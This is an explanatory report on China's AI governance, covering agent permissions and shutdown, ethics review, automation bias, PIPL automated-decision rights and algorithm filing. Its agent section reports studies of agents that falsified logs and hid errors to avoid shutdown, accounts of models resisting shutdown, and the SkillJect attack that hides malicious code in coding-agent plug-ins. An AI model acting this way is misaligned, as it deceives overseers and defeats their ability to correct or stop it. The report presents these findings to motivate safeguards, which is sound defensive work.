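TC260 warns of stolen credentials and impersonation, so the first step is to give a shop's refund agent its own account instead of an employee's login. The payment system can then record whether the agent or the employee approved a refund, and the shop can cancel the agent's access without locking anyone else out.

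TC260 also warns against giving agents too many permissions, which can let them use tools, reach data or carry out sensitive operations when they shouldn't. The refund agent needs to read the customer's order and return money to the original card, up to the price paid, but it doesn't need to change bank details. The payment system should enforce these limits, since an agent can misread a written instruction and an attacker can override one. A spending cap would also limit losses. If the agent normally pays out about 42,000 yuan an hour, the shop could set the payment system to pause at 60,000. In the example above, the pause would come after about 43 minutes, and the shop would lose 60,000 yuan instead of 500,000.

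A shop can then ask a person to confirm the actions that remain risky, such as a refund of more than 500 yuan or a payment to a new card. ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026) describes China's emerging rules for agents as an effort to keep decision-making authority with the user. Asking for confirmation too often will defeat this purpose, because people stop reading requests they nearly always approve.

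Even a well-configured agent depends on tools that other people wrote. *SkillJect*, a technical paper summarised in Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), describes an attack on coding agents through their plug-in packages. The attack hides malicious code in a package's helper scripts and uses innocent-looking instructions to trigger it. It succeeded 95% of the time across four models, compared with 11% for simply inserting malicious instructions.

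In July 2026 TC260 published a practice guide, also voluntary, on deploying and using agents safely. The PCPD (2026), Hong Kong's privacy regulator, drew on it for a checklist that advises users to get installation files from official channels and check that they are authentic and intact. These checks can detect tampering after a package is released, but they offer no protection if the publisher wrote the malicious script. Tight permissions limit the damage in either case.

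Logs need protection from the agent itself. Researchers at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile put ten leading models in dilemmas where an agent could finish its task only by doing something malicious. Eight of them misbehaved in more than 65% of cases, according to Concordia AI. When an agent expected to be shut down, it falsified logs and hid errors to keep running. The researchers designed the dilemmas to force a conflict, so these rates are weak evidence of how often agents misbehave in ordinary work. The results are still a good reason to have the payment system write the log and to deny the agent permission to edit it.

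The agent should also have no control over its off switch. Based on reports of models that resisted shutdown, TC260 concludes that such behaviour challenges people's ability to control and interrupt AI. A shutdown script is a poor safeguard if the agent can edit it, so the shop should be able to cancel the agent's credentials from a separate system. The payment system will then refuse any instructions from the agent.

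Stopping an agent halfway through a task can itself cause problems. If the agent has paid a refund but not yet marked the order as refunded, the customer can claim again. The shop also needs a way to find and repair unfinished work. AIR, an experimental system from Tianjin University, detects incidents while an agent is running, guides the agent in containing and recovering from them, and writes new rules to prevent a repeat. According to Concordia AI, it succeeded more than 90% of the time at each stage in its developers' tests.

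The government has adopted much of this agenda as policy. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reports that the CAC, the NDRC and the MIIT jointly issued guidelines on agents in May 2026. The guidelines describe safety, reliability and trustworthiness as "bottom-line requirements" (translation: the newsletter Sinocism) and call for better tools to detect, block and recover from an agent's non-compliant behaviour. But they are a policy document that sets tasks for government and industry, and a company can't be fined for falling short of them.

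Binding duties could follow through standards. The three agencies support mandatory standards for agents in healthcare, transport, media and public security, so a hospital's agent may face binding technical requirements well before a shop's refund agent does. TC260 has separately published a report on agents that identifies 11 threats and proposes eight standards, six of them as priorities for the next year or two. Its suggested measures include limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene. Concordia AI expects a basic security framework to come first.

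### Ethics review before development

Permissions and off switches control a system once it is running, while ethics review can stop a project or change its design before engineers build anything. The general rules for this review are the Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review, which the science ministry and nine other bodies issued in 2023. They bind universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies.

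Most projects covered by China's ethics review rules need one review, by an ethics committee. Seven kinds of work also need a second review by outside experts. Several are biological, such as some research that alters human embryos, but one is the development of automated decision systems with a high degree of autonomy for settings that pose risks to safety or personal health.

A project has to meet both parts of that description. Software that drives a car without supervision does, and so does a system that adjusts a patient's anaesthetic by itself. The refund agent is autonomous but endangers nobody, so it isn't covered. The bank's loan program probably isn't either, even though a refusal can seriously harm an applicant. The category covers only development, so a hospital that buys a finished system doesn't trigger the expert review by using it. The list doesn't define "highly autonomous",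 so the developer and its committee make the first judgement.

| Stage under the 2023 measures | Who acts | Normal time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The project's leader submits the plan, its ethical risks and the measures to control them | Before the work starts |
| First review | An ethics committee of at least seven people, including outsiders; at least five attend, and two-thirds of those present must agree | 30 days after the committee accepts the application |
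| Expert review, for listed projects only | At least five experts convened by the local or industry authority; no member of the first committee may take part | 30 days after the authority receives the request |
| Follow-up | The ethics committee | At least every 12 months, or every 6 months for listed projects |
| Emergency procedure | The committee and, for listed projects, the outside experts | 72 hours for everything |

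The committee can approve a project, ask for changes or reject it. An autonomous driving project that passes both reviews without changes would normally wait up to two months. Developers can skip the expert review if the work already requires state approval and ethics is a condition of that approval.

On 2 April 2026 the MIIT and nine other institutions added measures specifically for AI, which are also binding. Organisations must set up AI ethics committees to review projects before they proceed. The draft required this only "where conditions permit", but Concordia AI notes that the final text drops the qualification. Organisations can also send projects to outside service centres. A centre can carry out the first review or the additional expert review that certain high-risk projects need, but not both for the same project.

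The service centres should help small companies that don't have seven suitable people. They may also have an incentive to be lenient, since a company can take its next project elsewhere if a centre is too strict. CAICT, the state think tank, plans to help develop standards for the reviews and has signalled that it may set up a service centre, so it could end up providing a service whose standards it helped to write. The China Electronics Standardization Institute is also preparing standards, including some on risk assessment, review procedures and the skills reviewers need.

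### Human leadership and the duty to intervene

TC260 published the Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0, a voluntary practice guideline translated by SESEC, on 19 May 2026. The guideline states plainly that "the leadership over AI applications belongs to humans" (quoted in Jiang and Shi, 2026, *China promotes human-centered AI governance*). TC260 asks companies to set up mechanisms for human control, emergency response and intervention at key stages. People should also continue to judge, supervise, intervene and correct, so that AI does not excessively replace human decisions.

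Tsinghua University, Alibaba, Huawei and the AI company DeepSeek all helped to draft the guidelines, according to the World Internet Conference (2026), an international organisation based in Beijing. The three companies therefore helped to shape the principle they are now supposed to follow. The principle leaves room for judgement about what counts as a key stage. The shop could argue that a 20-yuan refund isn't one, and most people would agree, but a bank would find it harder to argue that about a refused mortgage.

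China has made intervention a binding duty for one type of product, human-like companion services. The CAC and four other agencies issued measures on these services on 10 April 2026, and the measures took effect on 15 July. They cover chatbots that simulate a personality and offer sustained emotional interaction, but exclude ordinary customer service, study aids and work assistants.

*Love, Simulated* (Roeingh, 2026) describes two levels of response in Article 13. If a provider detects extreme emotions in a user, it must promptly generate comforting content and encourage the user to seek help, which the chatbot can do by itself. If a user faces, or clearly says they face, a situation that endangers life or health, such as self-harm or suicide, the provider must intervene and promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact.

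The December 2025 draft went further and required a human to take over the conversation in such cases. The agencies replaced this with a duty to take "necessary intervention measures", which Concordia AI calls softer. A company might now automate the whole response, including the message to a relative such as the user's mother, who would then be the first person to learn of the danger.

False alarms help to explain the change. Suppose a service has a million users in a month and 500 of them are in danger. If its detector catches 90% of those 500 and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it produces 450 genuine alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Under the draft, employees would have had to take over more than 10,000 conversations. A provider that skips human checks and contacts a relative after every alarm will needlessly frighten about 10,000 families and reveal private conversations, so a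 careful provider will still want employees to screen the alarms.

Breaches can bring fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or 100,000 to 200,000 if the breach endangers life or health and causes actual harm. The higher band relies on an exception to the State Council's usual cap on fines in departmental rules. These sums are small for a large platform, but several closed their companion features. Roeingh reports that Tencent's Yuanbao did so on 30 June and Alibaba's Qianwen on 15 July, while ByteDance's Doubao gave users three months to move their data to a sister app. The cost of complying and regulators' power to suspend a service probably influenced these decisions more than the fines did.

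The measures also protect users' control. Providers must not aim to control users psychologically or make them addicted. They must remind users after two hours of continuous use, and they may not prolong a conversation to stop someone from leaving.

### Whether the human catches the mistake

All these arrangements rely on people noticing when they are shown a wrong answer. But psychologists have long documented automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily.

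*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors trained in using AI still scored lower on diagnosis when ChatGPT's advice contained errors. The participants were 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's advice. Half the doctors received sound advice throughout, while the rest received advice with errors planted in three of the six cases. The first group scored 85% on average and the second 73%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the whole gap came from the three cases with faulty advice, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower.

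Experience offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 breast scans with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves and made 12 of the last 40 wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Even among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

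Both studies were small and took place in medicine, where cases are harder than most refund decisions. Wrong advice was also far more common than it would be in a commercial product. The harder cases could make the results too pessimistic, since they encourage people to rely on the machine. The frequent errors could make the results too optimistic, because a reviewer who sees one error in a hundred has less reason to stay alert than one who sees three in ten.

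If the refund agent gets 1% of its decisions wrong, it makes 200 mistakes a day. At the rates in the mammography study, expert reviewers would let about 109 of them through and novices about 160. Those rates may not carry over to refunds, but the number of mistakes that reach customers depends heavily on how often reviewers miss them, which the shop has probably never measured.

TC260's human-leadership principle addresses part of this problem by asking people to keep judging and correcting, which requires more than formal sign-off. But the principle contains no test of whether they succeed, so the shop with five clerks and seven seconds per request could claim to follow it. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act explicitly mentions automation bias. The duty in the companion measures doesn't help either, because it applies only after a provider has detected a danger. Ethics committees are better placed,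 because they see a project before it starts and can ask for evidence that the human reviewers catch errors. The planned standards for ethics review would be a natural place to require that evidence.

The shop could easily collect such evidence by slipping 200 deliberately wrong proposals into the clerks' queue and counting how many they reject. If they reject 160, their catch rate is 80%, with a margin of error of about 6 points. The shop would have to make sure the planted refunds aren't paid, and repeat the test regularly because the clerks' attention fades.

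Changing how the clerks work could also raise the share of planted errors they catch. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared ways of presenting AI advice to 199 people. Designs that made people think first, for instance by having them decide before they saw the advice, reduced overreliance more than adding an explanation did, but participants liked the most effective designs least. A shop that made its clerks decide every case first would lose most of the time the agent saves, so it might do this only for large refunds and a random sample of small ones. If the clerks still caught only a fifth of the planted errors, the shop should grade its agent as though nobody were confirming the refunds.

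## The individual's right to an explanation and to refuse an automated decision

Under Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), which is binding, people can require a company to explain an automated decision that has a major effect on their interests. They can also refuse to let the company make such a decision by automated means alone.

The rights to an explanation and to refuse an automated decision are in the third and last paragraph of Article 24 of PIPL. The first two paragraphs cover fairness, prices and marketing, and they apply however small the effect on the person. PIPL also binds state bodies, with some special provisions.

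### Fair results, prices and marketing

In DigiChina's *Translation* (2021) of PIPL, Article 24 requires a company that uses automated decisions to guarantee "the transparency of the decision-making" and the fairness of the result, but it does not specify who should be able to see how the decision works. Article 17 partly answers this by requiring a company to tell people in plain language, before it uses their data, who it is, why and how it will use the data, what kinds of data it needs and how long it will keep them. This notice is general, so it doesn't explain to a loan applicant why her application was refused.

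Because the fairness duty covers the result, a lender can breach it even if its program ran as designed. The legal scholar Wang Menglu (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Decision-Making in China*, gives the example of Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company that built its systems on data about heavy internet users and so may undervalue customers who do little online. But PIPL contains no measure of fairness. A lender could aim to approve the same share of urban and rural applicants, or to make mistakes at the same rate for both groups, but it often can't do both.

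The same paragraph bans unreasonable differences in prices and other terms of trade. The legislature added this ban after the first draft, since DigiChina's *Translation* (2020) of that draft has no such clause. The ban addresses a common complaint in China that platforms charge regular customers more because a program predicts they won't look elsewhere. For example, a travel app might charge a new customer 400 yuan for a room and a regular customer 460 yuan for the same room.

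Companies can still charge different prices for a good reason. Under China's 2021 antitrust guidelines for platforms, a dominant company can justify different prices if they result from temporary discounts for new users. By the same logic, a lender could probably charge a higher rate to a borrower who is more likely to default, but it would have trouble defending a higher rate for someone whose browsing history suggests he urgently needs cash.

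The second paragraph covers marketing and pushed content, such as a news feed. A company that targets people automatically must also offer either a version that ignores their personal characteristics or a convenient way to refuse. The 2020 draft required the untargeted version, but the final text lets the company choose either option. Users don't have to give a reason or show any harm. Those who pick the untargeted version will still see advertisements.

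### Switching off recommendations

The algorithm provisions of 2022, a binding departmental rule, give users of online services more detailed rights. Under Article 17 in DigiChina's *Translation* (2022), a service must let users either choose recommendations that ignore their characteristics or switch recommendations off. If a user switches them off, the service must immediately stop recommending. A writer for Caixin soon found the switch in the settings of Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, and Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site.

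Users can also choose or delete the tags that a service uses to target them. Someone whom a shopping app has tagged as expecting a baby can remove that tag and still get other recommendations. An earlier draft prohibited discriminatory or biased tags, but the regulators removed those words. PIPL's general duty of fairness still applies, but in practice a user may have to find an offensive tag and delete it herself.

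If a service's algorithms have a major influence on users' rights and interests, the provider must give an explanation "according to the law". The provisions don't require users to ask for it first, whereas PIPL gives individuals a right to request one. The difference may not matter much, because "according to the law" probably refers to PIPL. Providers must also offer a convenient way to complain and state how long a reply will take.

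The provisions cover algorithms that provide information to users online, including those that dispatch work. A food delivery app that assigns orders to couriers therefore has to follow both the provisions and PIPL. A bank that scores a paper application in a branch probably has to follow only PIPL.

### What counts as a major effect

PIPL doesn't define a "major" influence, so the company first judges whether a decision has one, and a regulator or court may later overrule it. The 2020 draft gave the rights to anyone who "believes" that an automated decision has a major influence on them. Under that wording, a viewer who believed this of a film recommendation could have demanded an explanation. The final text requires the decision to actually have a major influence, so companies don't have to answer trivial requests, but they can also dismiss serious ones more easily.

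The law firm Baker McKenzie's *Artificial Intelligence, Profiling and Automated Decision Making* describes the Chinese right in European terms, as covering decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. This is a convenient guide for multinational companies that already follow the European rules, but PIPL doesn't mention legal effects, and a Chinese court could apply the right to a different set of decisions.

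TC260's *GB/T 35273—2020* (2020), a recommended standard on personal information security, predates PIPL but covers automated decisions that significantly affect people. Its examples include decisions that set a person's credit or loan limit and decisions that screen job candidates. Courts can use a recommended standard to interpret a vague legal term. *Judicial Application of Technical Standards in Personal Information Protection Cases* (Zhou, Meng and Li, 2025) proposes that judges first identify the legal rule that governs a case and then work out how a standard connects to it.

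Article 24 refers to a decision with a major influence, which clearly covers a refused mortgage but not a film recommendation. Many small decisions that add up are harder to classify. If a delivery app gives a courier three fewer orders a day, at 6 yuan each, he loses 468 yuan over 26 working days. No single assignment has a major effect on him, but the rule used to assign orders might. The app's operator could insist that each assignment be considered separately. The courier has the better argument if one stable score, such as a customer rating, determines all his assignments, because the operator has then made one decision about him and applied it many times.

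### When a program decides alone

PIPL's right to refuse covers only decisions made "solely" by automated means, while its right to an explanation doesn't have that limit. The law defines automated decision-making as using a computer program to analyse or assess someone's behaviour, interests, finances, health or credit, and making a decision. This definition doesn't exclude cases in which a human takes part. On the most natural reading, a lender that has an officer properly review each rejection must still explain it, but the applicant can't use the right to refuse, because the program didn't decide alone.

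A lender could reply that the officer makes the decision and its program only provides a recommendation, so Article 24 doesn't apply. This argument is plausible if the officer often departs from the program's recommendations, but much less plausible if she follows them 999 times in 1,000.

PIPL also doesn't specify how much a person must be involved in a decision before it stops counting as solely automated. A nominal check can't be enough, because any company could then get around the right to refuse by paying someone to click "confirm".

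Some companies use a program for only one stage of a decision. For example, an employer's program might cut 10,000 job applications to 100, which a manager reads before hiring five people. The manager makes a real decision about those 100 applicants, but the program alone rejects the other 9,900, who have the most reason to want a human to look at their applications.

People also can't refuse an automated decision unless they know a program is involved. The Article 17 notice must cover how a company handles their data, but a lender might write only that it will "assess your application". Unless regulators require clearer wording, many applicants will find out too late or not at all.

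### The impact assessment

Under Article 55 of PIPL, a company must carry out an impact assessment before it uses personal data for automated decisions. This duty is binding and doesn't depend on a major effect. Under Article 56, the assessment must cover:

- whether the purpose and method of using the data are lawful, legitimate and necessary;
- how the use affects people's rights and interests, and what security risks it creates;
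- whether the protective measures are lawful, effective and suited to the degree of risk.

Lenders have a further reason to do the assessment because PIPL treats financial account data as sensitive. They normally need separate consent to use this data, and they must tell applicants why they need it and how its use will affect them.

A company must keep the assessment report and its records of how it handled the data for at least three years. PIPL doesn't require the company to publish the report or show it to the people affected, but regulators can inspect the company's records.

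Three years may also be too short. If the period runs from the date of the report, a lender that wrote one in January 2026 could destroy it in January 2029. But an applicant refused in December 2028 would normally have until December 2031 to sue, because the general limitation period in China's Civil Code is also three years. A careful lender would keep the report for three years after the last decision that relied on it.

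PIPL also sets no schedule for repeating the assessment, even though a program's effects can change as its users or data change. GB/T 35273-2020 recommends repeating it at least once a year for systems that significantly affect people. It also recommends providing a channel for complaints about automated results and having a person review those results.

### What the 2025 standard adds

TC260 has since written a standard specifically for these decisions, *GB/T 45392-2025* (2025), which took effect on 1 October 2025. It is only a recommended standard, although its title refers to "security requirements". However, its scope clause covers its use by regulators and outside assessors in supervising and evaluating companies, so a lender has a practical reason to follow it.

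The standard divides an automated decision into two processes. In "feature generation", a program turns raw personal data into information about someone's finances, health, preferences or other characteristics. In "decision making", a program uses those features to reach a result. For example, one program might read a borrower's bank records and count two late payments, and another might turn that count into a credit score.

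This distinction is useful for explanations because a lender that explained only the second program's formula would miss a mistake made by the first. Suppose a repayment was due on a Saturday and the bank processed it on Monday. The first program might count it as late, and the second would then apply a sensible formula to a wrong number.

The clauses follow roughly the order in which a lender would work:

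1. While developing the algorithm, the lender assesses its impact, checks its reliability and its training and test data, writes technical documentation and arranges for humans to intervene.
2. When generating features, it follows requirements on handling personal data and on secure computation.
3. Before making a decision, it informs the person.
4. In making the decision, it protects the person's rights.
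5. It also meets the special requirements for its field.

The fields include education and job opportunities, credit and insurance, eligibility for welfare, and labour relations. MLex's *China sets security standards for automated decision-making using personal data* (2025) also mentions special requirements for decisions about children and the elderly. The inclusion of credit is some evidence that a loan refusal counts as a decision with a major effect, but it isn't conclusive, because the list also includes marketing and ordinary sales.

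The standard is also relevant to lenders that buy their models. Mok (2023), in *Secretariat of the National Information Security Standardization Technical Committee, Information Security Technology*, describes an August 2023 draft that addressed both algorithm developers and companies that handle personal data. The final scope clause names only the companies, although it covers their algorithm development. A lender that buys a model should therefore make sure its contract entitles it to the developer's documentation. If the supplier also processes applicants' data for the lender, PIPL requires the supplier to help the lender meet its duties.

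Ant, Alibaba, Baidu, JD.com and the travel company Ctrip helped draft the standard, as did several law firms and universities. Zhang Linghan, who led one of the unofficial AI law drafts, was among the main individual drafters. The companies' involvement probably made the standard more practical, but it also gave businesses that rely on automated decisions a chance to soften it.

In 2021 the People's Bank of China, the central bank, issued voluntary specifications for evaluating AI algorithms in finance, which Wang notes include criteria for explainability. TC260 plans to revise GB/T 35273-2020 to align it with PIPL, according to *China Cybersecurity and Data Protection* (Gong, Luo and Dong, 2025). The 2025 standard takes many of its definitions from GB/T 35273-2020, so the revision could affect both.

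### A loan refusal with three explanations

Imagine an online lender that starts every applicant at 600 points, adds 2 points for each month of repayment history and takes off 40 for each late payment. The pass mark is 650. A man applies with 30 months of history and two late payments, and the program calculates his score:

600 + (2 × 30) − (40 × 2) = 580

The program refuses him, and he asks why. The lender could answer in three ways.

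| Type of explanation | What the lender could tell him |
|---|---|
| The general rule | We score applicants on their months of repayment history and their number of late payments. The pass mark is 650. |
| The factors in his case | You scored 580. Your 30 months of history added 60 points, and your two late payments took off 80. |
| The change that would reverse the result | With no late payments, you would have scored 660 and passed. |

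The applicant can check whether the lender has the right information about him by comparing the factors in his case with his bank statements. He can't do this with the general rule, which is true for every applicant. If he has never paid late, he can use Article 46 of PIPL to require the lender to correct its records, and his score would rise to 660. If only one of the late payments was a mistake, he would score 620 and still fail.

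A good impact assessment would estimate how many people mistakes like this could affect. One false late payment is enough for the program to refuse any applicant whose true score is at least 650 but below 690. If 100,000 people apply in a year, the lender's records wrongly show one late payment for 1% of them, and a fifth of those applicants have true scores in that range, the program will wrongly refuse 200 people.

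The third type is a counterfactual explanation. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) proposed it as a way to tell people what would have changed a decision without revealing how the whole program works.

But more than one change can reverse the same decision. If both late payments are real, the man can't undo them, but he would also pass with 65 months of history, because 600 + 130 − 80 = 650. He could reapply in 35 months, provided the formula stays the same and he pays on time. Another late payment would add 20 months to the wait. Learning when he could reapply is more useful to him than learning that he should have paid on time, but the lender could truthfully give either answer.

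PIPL doesn't clearly state which type of explanation the lender must give him. The Chinese text of Article 24 requires the lender only to "give an explanation" and doesn't specify what it must explain, so a lender could argue that explaining the general rule is enough.

Article 24 is better read as requiring the lender to explain the factors in his case. His right arises from a particular decision about him, and an answer that would be the same for every applicant hardly explains that decision. Article 48 already lets anyone ask a company to explain its rules for handling personal data, which suggests that Article 24 is meant to require something more. The lender could reply that those rules concern the use of data, so a general account of its scoring would go beyond them. But a general account wouldn't help him find a mistake in his records, and his right to correct them is of little use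 if he doesn't know which records affected the decision.

Article 24 less clearly requires a lender to offer the counterfactual. A lender should usually provide one anyway, since it takes almost no effort to calculate and shows the applicant what to do next.

### Trade secrets, vague answers and dead ends

Lenders often object that explanations would reveal trade secrets, and they have a point about exact scores. Three applicants could work out the example formula's starting score, points per month and deduction per late payment by comparing their results. They could do this if, for example, one has 30 months and two late payments and scores 580, another has 30 months and no late payments and scores 660, and a third has 10 months and no late payments and scores 620.

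The lender can avoid this by giving reasons without points. It could tell the man that his two late payments counted most against him and that a longer history would have helped. He could still check his records, and a competitor would learn very little. A real model with hundreds of inputs would also be much harder to reconstruct from individual explanations.

Applicants might also use explanations to manipulate the program's decisions. Paying on time to get a better result does the lender no harm. The risk is that the program relies on something like the time of day they apply, which they can change without becoming more likely to repay, but a factor that easy to manipulate is a poor basis for a loan decision anyway.

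Trade secrets can therefore justify leaving out details, but not refusing to explain at all. Article 24 contains no exception for them. European guidance also bars companies from citing trade secrets to withhold the information altogether, according to *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of explanations under EU data protection law. If someone needs to examine the full formula, the lender can show it to a regulator in confidence.

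Another objection is that PIPL sets no deadline for an explanation, no minimum content and no test of accuracy. Wang lists inadequate rules on algorithmic transparency among the weaknesses of the Chinese system and suggests adding algorithmic audits.

The lack of a fixed form matters because the company writing the explanation may want to hide something. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that explanations produced after a decision are unreliable in these situations. Different methods can give different explanations of the same result, and the company chooses among them. Even with the simple formula, the lender could truthfully tell the man that his history was 35 months too short and never mention the late payments, which might be the lender's own mistake.

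Defenders of the law can rightly say that no single form of explanation would suit both a shopping discount and a mortgage, but regulators could still set minimum content for important decisions. They could require a lender to list every fact that counted against an applicant and the value it used for each. An auditor could then check the list by rerunning the stored application, although for a neural network this wouldn't verify the full reasoning.

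If the lender rejects the man's request for an explanation, it must tell him why, and he can sue. The 2020 draft doesn't include this right to sue. The right is more useful to someone who gets no answer than to someone who gets a vague one, because the person with the vague answer would first have to persuade a court that it was inadequate.

PIPL gives people the right to refuse an automated decision, but it doesn't expressly require a company to have a human decide instead. If a loan applicant refuses, the lender might reply that it has no other way to assess him and close his application.

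The borrower could rely on Article 16, which prohibits companies from denying people a service because they won't consent to the use of their data, unless the data are necessary for the service. He could argue that the lender needs his repayment history but doesn't need to assess it without a human. The lender could answer that he has already consented to the use of his data, so Article 16 doesn't apply, and that human review is too expensive for small loans.

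Cost is a weaker objection to human review if few applicants request it. Suppose an officer costs 60 yuan an hour and takes 20 minutes to review an application, so each review costs 20 yuan. A one-month loan of 1,000 yuan at 1.5% interest earns only 15 yuan, so reviewing every application would lose money. But if only one applicant in 50 asks for a review, the average cost is 0.4 yuan per application.

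The right to refuse an automated decision is of little use to people who need the service unless it includes a right to human review. Someone who can refuse only by giving up the loan already had that choice before PIPL. The law's text doesn't settle whether human review is required, and the clearest support for it is a recommendation in GB/T 35273-2020, a voluntary standard.

A human review must also be able to change the result. If the officer has to apply the same formula and pass mark, the man will score 580 again. Wang warns that algorithms can treat individuals unfairly through statistically sound inferences. For example, late payments predict default in general, but this man might have paid late both times because he was in hospital. An officer with the authority to disregard the late payments could raise his score to 660 and approve the loan.

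## What companies must disclose about their algorithms

Some binding Chinese rules require companies to disclose facts about their algorithms before anyone asks, whereas PIPL's right to an explanation helps only people who ask about a decision that has already affected them. Most of these disclosure duties come from the 2022 algorithm provisions and the 2023 generative AI measures, both departmental rules. Companies must disclose different information to the regulator, the public and users.

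| Audience | What it receives | Binding source |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Identity papers, data sources, model design, a self-assessment of risks and user numbers; for generative AI, also test questions and blocked keywords | Algorithm provisions, Articles 24 and 28; generative AI measures, Articles 17 and 19 |
| Public | A short register entry, and a general account of how the algorithm works | Algorithm provisions, Articles 16 and 25 |
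| User | Notice that an algorithm is in use, its filing number and a link to the entry; labels on AI-generated content | Algorithm provisions, Articles 16 and 26; labelling measures |

### Who has to file

Companies must file an algorithm with the CAC if their service has "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities" (DigiChina's translation), meaning it can shape what people think or get them to act together. The provisions don't define either phrase, but a binding 2018 rule on security assessments gives examples such as forums, chat groups, live streaming and short video. It also includes any other service that gives the public a channel for opinions or can mobilise people for a particular activity.

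*Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) reports that the CAC applies the test so broadly that in practice it covers all AI services open to the Chinese public, including chatbots and image generators, even if a foreign company developed them.

The test suits a news feed better than a program that assigns orders to couriers, because that program affects couriers' income more than anyone's opinions. The CAC still has a filing template for such dispatch algorithms. A bank's loan-scoring program probably falls outside the filing duty, since it neither spreads information nor brings people together. The register therefore leaves out some of the automated decisions that matter most to individuals.

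### Filing an algorithm, step by step

Suppose a food delivery company that has to file introduces a new program for assigning orders.

1. The company assesses the program's risks, using a CAC template. There are seven templates, for different kinds of algorithm. All of them cover risk controls and users' rights, but only the dispatch template also requires the company to evaluate the program's decisions.
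2. Within 10 working days of starting the service, it files the self-assessment online with details of the company, the algorithm and the product, and the text it proposes to publish.
3. The national or provincial CAC office has 30 working days to check that the file is complete. It then issues a filing number and publishes the entry, or refuses and explains why.
4. The company displays the number prominently in its app, with a link to the published information.
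5. It reports any change to the filed information within 10 working days. If it closes the service, it has 20 working days to cancel the filing.

If the company and the CAC both take all the time allowed, the program will run for 40 working days, or eight weeks, before it gets a filing number. This does not fit well with Pi and colleagues' description of the system as "pre-market approval". Under Article 24, the company's time to file starts when the service begins, and Article 25 requires officials to accept any complete file. Practice is stricter than the text because some app stores won't list a new app without a filing number, so a company that depends on those stores has to file before it launches.

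The file a company submits is much longer than the public entry. It includes the business licence, proof that the person responsible for the algorithm works for the company, the sources of the data, the model's architecture and logic, the number of monthly users and the protections for young people. The public entry gives only the algorithm's name and type, the company, the product, the main purpose and the filing number.

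A courier who looks up the delivery app might learn that a named company uses a dispatch algorithm to match orders with couriers, which he already knew. He would want to know whether turning down an order lowers his chance of getting the next one. If the company has written that down anywhere, it is in the part of the file he can't see.

Until recently, even the six facts were hard to look up. Pi and colleagues found no way to search the register and had to work from batches of Word documents that the CAC published from time to time. On 9 November 2026 the CAC replaced the old system with a single one for algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and blockchain services. The CAC's notice lists easier public queries among the new system's purposes, and IT Home, a Chinese technology news site, reports that people can search by company, filing name or filing number. These searches work well for people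 who know what to look for, but a researcher who wanted to compare every dispatch algorithm would need to search by type.

### What companies must publish themselves

Article 16 of the algorithm provisions applies to recommendation services whether or not they have to file with the register. These services must tell users clearly that they use recommendation algorithms, and must publish the algorithms' basic principles, purpose and main workings "in a suitable manner".

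A delivery company could write: "We match orders with couriers using distance, time and other factors to improve efficiency." Or it could write: "We exclude couriers more than 3 km from the restaurant and rank the rest by expected delivery time. A late delivery lowers your rank for seven days, but turning down an order does not." The second version would let couriers plan their day and challenge mistakes, without helping a rival copy the model that predicts delivery times.

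The provisions don't clearly require the longer version. Article 12 only encourages companies to make their rules for search, ranking and display more transparent and understandable. A regulator could still decide that the first version fails to describe the "main" workings, but the company would have a reasonable defence.

### The separate process for generative AI

The 2023 measures cover services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. They exclude systems that a company or university develops or uses but does not offer to the public there. Under Article 17, a provider whose service could shape opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm.

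These short requirements have grown into a review of the model itself. Besides the usual file, the provider submits its service agreement, its rules for data labelers, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. Officials from the local CAC office then consult the company and test the model, often over several rounds. Pi and colleagues note that no published rule explicitly provides for these meetings and tests. They also describe the 2025 standard on generative AI security, GB/T 45654-2025, as a de facto benchmark for the review, so a company that ignores this recommended standard may not get its filing number.

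This process can fairly be called "pre-market approval", and it takes longer than an ordinary algorithm filing. In February 2026, Beijing officials said it took an average of two months in the city, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). They had introduced one-on-one guidance for companies, and 216 models in the city had completed it.

A company that builds its product on someone else's filed model follows an easier procedure. For example, a travel agency that connects its app to such a model through a programming interface registers the app with the local CAC office. In Chinese, filing a model is called *beian* and registering an app is called *dengji*.

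The public record of a filing can be brief, even for a famous product. In July 2026, 网信北京's *关于发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026), a notice from Beijing's internet regulator, announced filings for seven generative AI services that run on phones. One was Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features. By November the filing also covered Apple's tablets and laptops, according to 第一财经's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). Customers can learn from this record that the service completed the filing process and which devices it runs on, but not what data Apple used for training or how the model performed in the CAC's tests.

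Inspectors can find out much more. Under Article 19 of the measures, which is binding, a provider must explain the source, scale and types of its training data, its labelling rules and how its algorithm works when regulators require it, and must give them technical and data support. If a chatbot keeps giving dangerous medical advice, an inspector can ask which medical texts the company used and what it told its labellers to treat as a good answer. The company should be able to answer both questions from its records. It will have more trouble explaining why the model gave a particular answer, because all explanations of large neural networks are limited.

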